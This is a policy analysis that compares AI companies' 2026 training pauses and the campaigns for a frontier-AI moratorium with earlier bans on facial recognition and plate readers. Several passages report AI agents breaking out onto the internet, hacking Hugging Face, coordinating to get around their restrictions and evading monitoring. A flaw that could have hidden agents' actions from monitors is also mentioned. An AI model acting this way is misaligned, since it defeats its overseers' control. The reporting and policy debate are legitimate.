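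Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less impressive relative to the company's own speed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company had stopped all work for six weeks, which it did not, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in about 92 weeks at the old speed.

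### What outsiders could check

| Pause | Stated condition for ending | When the public learned | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, 2019 | None, only "at this time" | When Axon made the decision | An ethics board that the company had appointed |
| IBM, 2020 | None | When IBM had already stopped offering the product | None |
| Amazon, 2020 | One year, then "until further notice" | When it began | None |
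| Microsoft, 2020 | A national law | When Smith announced it, though there were no police sales to stop | None |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks for some training; more evidence of good behaviour for the largest run | 18 August, probably at or near the end of the two weeks | Outside reviewers studied the incident |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company's confidence in its safeguards | 25 September for the start, 23 October for the end | Reviewers had not verified fixes to flaws they had found earlier |
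| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Completion of new safeguards | Weeks after it began | METR was to review the incidents |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Satisfactory safety progress by January | Before the planned end | Evaluators working inside the company |

In 2020 reporters and campaigners could look for evidence in public contracts and government disclosures, because the customers were public bodies. A training run takes place on a company's own or rented computers and leaves no such records, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether it has stopped, or why. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that online commenters suspected laboratories might use safety to explain away a training run that had gone badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and its costly security changes make it less likely, but a statement from the company cannot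 rule it out.

Outside evaluators are a partial answer. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches when Reuters reported on 23 October. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Evaluators with that much access might notice a large training run being carried out in secret. However, they work at the company's invitation, and checking a model's safety is a different job from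 certifying that nobody is training the next one.

OpenAI's condition in September was also harder to test than Microsoft's. Anyone could see whether Congress had passed a law on facial recognition, so Microsoft could not falsely claim that its condition had been met. OpenAI's condition was its own confidence, which only OpenAI could judge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

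### The case for pausing alone

A company can act much faster than a legislature. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all made their promises within 17 days of Floyd's murder. The EU's rule on live facial recognition took nearly four years from proposal to application, and Congress has passed nothing. OpenAI stopped some uses of its models immediately after the July incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field had to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

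The company is also the first to know of a possible danger. OpenAI's concern about Astra came from its own tests of an unreleased model, which no regulator had seen. A government with the power to order a pause would have needed OpenAI to report the results before it could act.

Pausing can also keep worried staff from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, so further departures were plausible, though there is no way to know how many the pause prevented.

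A pause also gives some evidence of what stopping costs a company. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news moves shares too and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the fear that any company that slows down will lose market value.

The 2020 promises mostly failed as a signal to lawmakers. Amazon said it was giving Congress time to act, but Congress did not use it. Nor were the promises neutral, since Microsoft had already backed a Washington State law that permitted police use under conditions and was sponsored by a Microsoft employee. A company that stops "until there is a law" gains influence over what that law says, and lawmakers may feel less urgency once the best-known sellers have stopped.

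The 2026 pauses sent a stronger message, because the companies stopped work they wanted to do and described the danger themselves. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as an example to other companies and called for a wider slowdown. Lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill when OpenAI slowed work on Astra, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The incidents probably influenced them more than the pause did. President Trump, however, told reporters in the week of OpenAI's September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

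Written promises had some effect in August. OpenAI had set its threshold for critical cyber capabilities years before it had a model that might cross it, and when Astra came close, the company slowed down as its framework required. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company said it needed a broader approach than the old document allowed, which is reasonable for a policy mostly written in 2023. The rewrite also meant that OpenAI would decide for itself what would trigger its next pause. Anthropic had given up its general commitment six months earlier and paused some training anyway, so the written rule may have mattered less than the shock of the incidents.

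## The campaign to pause frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. Campaigners want governments to impose a pause that the companies could not end on their own, but disagree about how much should stop. Some demand a worldwide halt to building and selling frontier models. Others would ban only a future kind of AI. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies want governments to prepare a way to slow AI development in case it becomes necessary.

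### From a six-month letter to a superintelligence ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No company agreed to the pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

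In the institute's next big effort, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Instead of ending on a set date, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Companies could keep training better models in the meantime as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, though nobody knows exactly where that line is.

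Employees of AI companies made a more cautious request to the US government on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and asked the government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

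The statement would not stop anything by itself. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a neutral body able to check that every company had slowed down.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

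The ban is broader than its title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would therefore ban AI that only matches people at those tasks. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human reasoning, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

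The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Others include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

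The pause on other advanced AI would last until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The pause would therefore depend largely on who ran the department. A president who disliked it could appoint someone to write lenient rules quickly, and one who liked it could leave the rules unfinished for years. The permanent ban would be harder to undo because that would take another act of Congress.

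Sanders had tried a different approach in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Companies could still train models on the computers they already had, so the effect on AI development would be gradual. But inspectors could enforce the ban easily, since a data centre is much harder to hide than a training run.

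Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar told an interviewer in November that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

### A global moratorium and a walkout

On 29 September civil society groups from around the world made the broadest demand of all, calling on governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI. The signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. They also want companies to stop deploying these models and investors to stop funding them. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group that signed the call, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

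The moratorium would last until five conditions were met: independent certification of models before release; disclosure of safety spending, failed tests and serious incidents; legal duties on companies to prevent harm to people and the environment; a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control; and strict limits on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance. Taken literally, the call would require withdrawing models that hundreds of millions of people already use. The signatories also asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty. Meeting the conditions would take years of lawmaking in many countries, so in practice the moratorium would be a ban of unknown length.

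The "Freeze AI" walkout followed on 20 October. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, was a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. It had begun work in August. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the demand as a pause on AI development until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". This works well as a rally slogan because people with very different worries can support it, but a legislator would still have to decide which models it covered and what counted as a plan.

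| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Unspecified |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading AI data centres in the US | An AI safety law | Congress |
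| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors" permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | For the temporary pause, safety rules and a review process | The new department |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI worldwide | Five conditions | Unspecified |
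| Freeze AI, October 2026 | AI development | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits | Unspecified, though the organisers want federal legislation |

### Who signed and who held back

Some of the people who had done most to expose the faults of facial recognition criticized the 2023 letter. Timnit Gebru, who had tested commercial face analysis software with Joy Buolamwini in *Gender Shades*, responded within days in a statement with three colleagues. They said the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands.

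By September 2026 some rights groups wanted a halt because of both the possible threat to human existence and more immediate harms. Their joint text mentions that threat in the same paragraph as fraud, surveillance, weapons and lost entry-level jobs. The signatories say they work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, the environment and civil liberties. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* puts their number at 60 or more.

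The best-known American opponents of police surveillance are largely missing from the pause campaign. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner groups, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United, but not the ACLU, EFF, EPIC or Fight for the Future. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which endorsed a broader declaration on AI in March 2026, is one link to the older campaigns against surveillance. Its founder, Marc Rotenberg, led EPIC when it campaigned against Total Information Awareness.

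Other digital rights groups have preferred to call for limits on particular uses or for enforcement of existing law. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, a statement with Amnesty International and more than 200 other signatories, calls for a halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the process of choosing and attacking targets. Access Now and Amnesty also signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which concerns an advisory body required by the EU's AI Act. These groups won part of what they wanted in the AI Act, so it makes sense for them to defend it. They might also lose influence with the officials writing the detailed rules if they demanded a stop to all frontier models.

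*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier 2026) compares four open letters on AI from this period. Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups that co-leads the project behind one of the letters.

| Letter | Date | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | Tools for slowing the frontier |
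| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* | September 2026 | More than 200 academics, civil society representatives and evaluators | Proper working conditions for outside evaluators |
| *Trust Needs Evidence* | October 2026 | 141 academics, officials, civil society leaders and company staff | Independent evaluation to shared standards |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* | October 2026 | 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly from outside the rich countries | Oversight based on human rights |

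All four groups were worried about the speed of AI development and wanted independent oversight. But they organised separately, at about the same time, and few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier concludes that the field lacks coordination. His sample leaves out the civil society moratorium and the walkout, so it covers people who want better supervision but hardly any who want a halt. Including those two campaigns would make the divisions look wider.

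Unions, faith groups and conservatives joined the campaign mainly through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The 42 organisations listed on its front page include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several parents' groups, as well as Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, had already signed the Statement on Superintelligence. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon both attended a conference on AI.

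The declaration's 42 endorsers have not agreed on a bill. One of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said "a more measured approach" was necessary. Only three of the endorsers, Evitable, Public Citizen and UltraViolet, are also among the walkout's 22 partners. The coalition looks broad when all the lists are combined, but a fairly separate set of organisations backs each effort.

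### Extinction, escaped agents, jobs and water

Campaigners draw much of their case for extinction risk from people inside the companies. Irreplaceable's website quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Such people know the technology well, and their warnings might damage their employers. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and he considered current models low-risk, a qualification the campaign page omits.

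The incidents of 2026 gave campaigners more concrete examples. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, recounts how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

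The messages make good campaign material but are weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can easily produce a dramatic sentence. The coordination and the slow discovery are more worrying. Sanders also cited researchers who had used AI to create new viruses as a sign that others could make bioweapons. The researchers made those viruses on purpose, so the example shows what people might do with AI, not that anyone lost control of it.

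The street campaign talks a lot about ordinary life, perhaps partly because extinction has not happened and the organisations that OpenAI's models hacked are not especially sympathetic victims. Irreplaceable lists careers, backyards, privacy and lives on its website as things its supporters refuse to sacrifice to the industry's profits. A sign at the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

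Mixing these complaints brings in nurses, climate groups and immigrants' rights activists who might not campaign over a risk they find hard to imagine. It also makes the demand less precise. A pause on training new models would not lower the water use of existing data centres or stop an employer from replacing staff with today's software, so people who joined over jobs could see little change.

Polls suggest that the public is sympathetic. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025, 64% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be made, and only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute had an interest in the result, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with. We also cannot tell from the answers how many people would accept a slower economy or a Chinese lead in exchange. Fortune's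 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites another poll in which Americans had become more concerned over the previous year about AI's effect on the environment.

Few of these people protest. About two dozen joined the rally at OpenAI, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), which also reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. If turnout was similar at the other sites, a few thousand people protested nationwide.

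Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which brought about a million people to Central Park in New York in June 1982. The freeze movement had been organising for two years by then, and Irreplaceable had existed for only about two months, so the gap in numbers is not as bad a sign as it looks. But the precedent is less encouraging than the group suggests, because the superpowers never adopted a freeze, though they did agree in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles.

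### Executives who want to slow down together

Some chief executives of AI companies have openly agreed with their critics. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei said something similar in February. On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that losing control of the future to AI was one of two outcomes the world had to avoid. According to the headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act when Sanders and Casar published their bill.

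Nearly all of these statements are conditional on everyone else slowing down too. Casar said that some people in the industry had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The condition is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, but it also lets an executive support a worldwide pause for years without having to stop anything.

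In August, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause and quoting their past commitments to stop if their systems became too dangerous, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On 3 September, he and Casar said none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour those commitments. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had halted some training in August, although the company released Astra, the model whose hacking abilities had worried it, on the day of their statement.

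The industry also spends money to oppose regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Brockman's donations do not strictly contradict Altman's calls for coordination, since someone can want one national standard and dislike most of the proposed bills. Still, members of Congress considering a vote for a pause know that the fund could spend against them at the next election.

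### Trump's refusal and the rival bills

President Trump has rejected the idea of a pause. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI development as a race with China, adding that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This put him at odds with Altman, Amodei and Musk, who had all asked for more government oversight.

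His administration has still held back models. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions followed few published rules. They also restricted only the use of finished models and left the companies free to train new ones, which is the opposite of what the pause campaign wants.

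Members of Congress have offered weaker alternatives. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), under which the Department of Energy would run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The bill has co-sponsors from Connecticut and Tennessee and would set a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It has been with a Senate committee since September 2025.

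Hawley's bill has support from both parties and real penalties, while each of the others lacks at least one of these. It would give the government test results that it could use to decide later whether to halt a model. Sanders and Casar want to stop first and evaluate afterwards.

States have moved faster. In September Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot". These laws regulate how companies develop and release models but do not stop them from training new ones.

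### The arguments against a pause

Politicians most often object that China would carry on. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese ones did not, the most capable AI in the world would belong to a rival government, and the danger of losing control of it would remain. Sanders and Casar answer that the United States should seek a treaty, and their bill would require the new department to work on one with the State Department. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, urged Trump to agree on inspections with Xi Jinping, China's leader, who was visiting Washington that week.

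Inspections are conceivable because a large training run uses so many chips and so much electricity. But no inspection system exists yet, and *Pacing the Frontier* is largely a request to build one. Trump has weakened his own side's argument by saying that the United States leads China "by a lot". A country with a large lead can pause briefly without losing it, though a pause with no end date would eventually erase any lead.

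Reason objects instead that the Sanders–Casar bill would punish today's AI for what a future system might do. The sponsors said in September that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and hack into computers, both of which are on their list of forbidden traits. The bill covers possession, and reckless as well as deliberate violations, so a literal reading could make people at every leading laboratory criminals. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

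This is a serious drafting fault, and it undercuts Casar's assurance that the bill would not stop all AI. Congress could fix it with measurable thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training, but a fixed number would soon be out of date because developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power. The trait that worries people most, the ability to speed up AI research, is also hard to separate from the coding skill that customers pay for.

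A pause would also delay benefits. Casar himself hopes for "medical breakthroughs" from AI, and if better models would find treatments sooner, some patients would die waiting for them. Supporters reply that researchers have barely begun to use existing models, so medicine would keep advancing during a pause on new ones. This argument works for a halt to training, but the civil society moratorium would also stop deployment, so its supporters would have to defend taking useful tools away from doctors and scientists.

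A pause could also make AI more dangerous. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that chips and methods would keep improving while training stopped. When the pause ended, companies could jump to a much more powerful system instead of dealing with problems gradually. Supporters can answer that the ban on new data centres would limit the growth of computing power, and that a regulator could let companies resume in stages.

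The reply about safety research has become stronger since 2023, because existing models now deceive, hack and evade controls in ways that researchers do not know how to prevent. A laboratory that stopped training for a year would therefore have plenty to study. It is much harder to say whether a year would be enough. Hardly anyone in the campaign has estimated how long the safety work would take, and the demands with the strictest conditions include no estimate.

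## What the lasting restrictions had in common

The seven surveillance cases contain twelve decisions worth comparing, because places within a case often chose differently.

| Case | What it restricted | Legal form | What ends it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Pentagon research on searching personal records | Funding ban with a secret exception | A new vote in Congress | Public programme closed; some tools moved to intelligence agencies |
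| San Francisco, 2019 | City use of facial recognition | Ban | Repeal | In force |
| Detroit, 2020 | Nothing, as the council refused to cancel the software | Court settlement of 2024 limiting how police use matches | Court enforcement ends after four years | Police use the software under the settlement |
| New Orleans, 2020 | City use of facial recognition and some other tools | Ban | Repeal | Ended in 2022; conditions replaced it |
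| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police use of facial recognition | Ban | A state law allowing use | Ended in 2022; conditions replaced it |
| California, 2020 | Facial recognition on police body cameras | Moratorium with a fixed end date | The date | Lapsed on 1 January 2023 |
| New York schools, 2020 | Biometric technology | Moratorium, then an order with no end date | A new order from the education commissioner | Facial recognition prohibited under the 2023 order |
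| European Union, 2025 | Live police use in public places | Partial ban | An amendment to the AI Act; national laws can open the exceptions | In force |
| Britain, 2021 | Nothing, as the government rejected a moratorium | None | Not applicable | Police use growing; ministers promise a statute |
| San Diego, 2026 | City use of licence plate readers | Withdrawn permission | A new council vote | In effect |
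| New Bedford, 2026 | City use of licence plate readers | Ban, possibly temporary | Repeal, or an end date if it has one | In force |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Some sales of facial recognition | Voluntary pauses | Each company's own decision | Narrow; police buy from other suppliers |

San Francisco's ban and New York's rule for schools are probably the best examples of restrictions that have lasted. Congress's funding cut-off also held for the public part of Total Information Awareness. The EU's rule is less than two years old, and San Diego and New Bedford acted only in November 2026. These three newer cases are evidence of how campaigners win restrictions, but it is too early to tell whether they can keep them.

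### How campaigns reach a decision

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 campaigns against automated systems, including police software, chatbots, exam grading and tools that allocate home care. Sixteen of the campaigns took place outside the United States. The researchers found cases through academic articles, three AI incident databases and conversations with experts, including members of an anti-surveillance campaign group. They kept cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, then sorted the events into recurring types.

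The researchers identified six stages. A campaign starts with discovery, when the public learns that a system exists or causes harm. During diagnosis, critics test the system or request official records about it, and during dissemination they publicise what they found. Dialogue with the system's owner follows, and then a decision to repair, keep or abandon the system. The researchers call the last stage death, which covers the aftermath, such as compensation for victims or the sale of the same product elsewhere. Campaigns can repeat, overlap or skip stages.

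New Orleans followed this sequence closely. In November 2020 the police admitted using face searches, and the council banned them the next month. But the sequence ends soon after the decision, so it cannot explain why the council reversed itself 19 months later.

The researchers classed 24 of the 40 systems as abandoned, but they included any system that at least one place had dropped, so this is not a success rate. One example is the predictive policing software sold by PredPol. The Los Angeles police stopped using it, but the company had contracts with dozens of other cities. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and in 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, bought some of its technology.

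Campaigns stopped consumer products faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Passing an explicit ban took far less time than suing under existing law. In Idaho, after an algorithm cut people's home care, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours winning a settlement. Every relevant law that Johnson and colleagues found prohibited using a system, not developing it, so the action against Total Information Awareness was unusual in targeting development.

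### Coalitions and victims

The closure of Total Information Awareness is a good example of a lasting restriction with support across party lines. Groups from the ACLU to the Eagle Forum opposed the programme, and its public version never reopened. The campaign against Flock has also reached both conservative Texas and liberal Cambridge, and it has produced far more cancellations than there have ever been local facial recognition bans.

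San Francisco's ban has lasted seven years, even though its coalition had only one member from outside the left and the civil liberties movement. The European Parliament passed its version of the AI Act, with a full ban on live scanning, by a large cross-party majority, but member governments still won back the exceptions. A broad coalition probably matters most where parties share power, as they did in Congress, and a city that one party dominates can do without one.

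Named victims have an even weaker connection with lasting restrictions. They did feature in the Flock cancellations, which multiplied after reports that officers had tracked former partners. But Detroit's council kept its facial recognition software even though the city had the country's best-known victim of the technology, Robert Williams. His lawsuit later produced strict rules on arrests rather than a ban. The restrictions in New York's schools and on Total Information Awareness came about without any named victims.

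In San Francisco, six officers forced Denise Green to her knees at gunpoint after a license plate reader made a mistake, and the city spent $500,000 settling lawsuits over her detention, according to Fortune (2019). Yet the ordinance that followed only regulated plate readers, while it banned facial recognition, which had not been involved in her detention.

Opponents of a restriction can also point to victims. Besides the serial rape case, the New Orleans police had a picture of a key witness to a shooting involving an officer but could not identify the person, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Rising Murder Rate Prompts Reversal, Revision of Facial Recognition Bans*.

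### Principle and accuracy

Campaigners give three main reasons for banning a technology, according to a report on AI "red lines" by ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression. The technology may be inaccurate, it may threaten human rights in ways that no safeguard can fix, or it may give governments and companies too much power over individuals. The report draws on interviews and expert meetings with campaigners in several countries. Because its purpose is to help them win bans, it is better evidence of their reasoning than of what works.

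ARTICLE 19 warns against relying on inaccuracy alone, because a company can improve its software. San Francisco and Virginia both support this advice. San Francisco's ordinance rests on findings about civil liberties and racial injustice, not wrong matches, and its ban stayed in place through several years of rapid technical progress. Virginia's legislators replaced their ban with a rule that software must be 98% accurate, a standard leading products already met.

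Other cases are less clear. When New York's officials kept facial recognition out of schools, they had a report that listed both false positives and privacy as concerns. New Orleans repealed its ban because of murders, and better software had little to do with it. MacMillan quotes the reasons two other cities gave for their bans. Jackson, Mississippi, said the technology misidentifies people of colour, women and children, while Portland, Maine, emphasised the civil rights of people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Nothing in the record of repeals suggests that bans justified by civil rights last longer than bans justified by misidentification.

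Arguments about accuracy are also effective in winning restrictions in the first place. Johnson and colleagues found that large audits often led directly to a decision to abandon a system, and that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they adopted moratoriums. A campaign that avoided discussing accuracy would give up its most persuasive evidence for a benefit that only Virginia clearly illustrates.

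### Defaults and existing users

The best-supported common feature is that the restrictions stayed in force unless someone acted to end them. California's moratorium expired although only nine senators voted against extending it, while New York's continued for more than a year past its earliest end date because nobody had yet made the required decision. San Francisco's ban and the EU's rule also stay in force if lawmakers do nothing. Amazon did extend a pause that had an end date, but only its own management had to agree.

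A favourable default protects a restriction from neglect, absent members and narrow defeats, but not from a determined majority. The restrictions in New Orleans and Virginia would have continued if nobody had acted, but both fell within two years because a majority wanted them gone. San Diego is an exception of a different kind, because campaigners won there even though the plate readers would have stayed if the council had done nothing.

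A default can also favor the police, as it does under San Francisco's Proposition E. A 2026 ordinance from the city's Board of Supervisors concerns electronic location tracking devices that the police had been trying out under that measure. The police could keep the devices unless the board voted against them, so opponents now need the majority that the police previously needed.

Bans are easier to keep if few people already use the technology. San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition two years before the ban, and hardly any New York schools had installed it. Detectives relied on face searches in Detroit, which refused a ban, and in New Orleans, which repealed one. There are exceptions. California's moratorium lapsed even though San Diego County's police had given up their facial recognition devices and the leading maker of body cameras was not selling the feature. San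 Diego and New Bedford both gave up cameras that their police were using.

Restrictions may be more likely to last when less other work depends on the tool. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems built into a bureaucracy. When courts struck down software that assessed people for home care, officials had to rush to train human assessors. A police force without plate readers can still investigate car thefts, though perhaps less successfully. New Bedford's police had managed without theirs for three months when the council voted.

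Campaigners rarely get the chance to act before a tool is in use. According to ARTICLE 19, this is because governments and companies seldom announce their plans, so activists learn about a system from a journalist or a records request. The police in New Orleans and New Bedford both kept quiet about their tools.

### Crime and monitoring

Rising crime weakened support for several restrictions. New Orleans repealed its ban after a steep rise in homicides, and publicity about robberies made California's senators nervous. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reported that EFF and other privacy groups largely blamed the reversals on increases in some types of urban crime.

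But most city bans survived the same years. Cities passed more of them in 2021, when fear of crime was high, but Biometric Update found no new ones in 2023, when killings were falling in most of the country. Providence's council voted against plate readers even though the mayor said the readers had helped after the shooting at Brown University. A rise in crime therefore seems to threaten a ban mainly when police can say they need the banned tool to deal with it.

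Monitoring by an organised group also has a mixed record. Secure Justice's lawsuit against San Francisco was still going when The Voice of San Francisco reported on it, and may have helped keep the ban meaningful. In New Orleans, however, Eye on Surveillance fought the repeal throughout and lost, as the ACLU did in California. The New Orleans group was still active in 2025, when it opposed a proposal for live facial recognition, which failed. Groups may also stay active because they have a law to defend, in which case the law's survival explains the monitoring, not the other way round.

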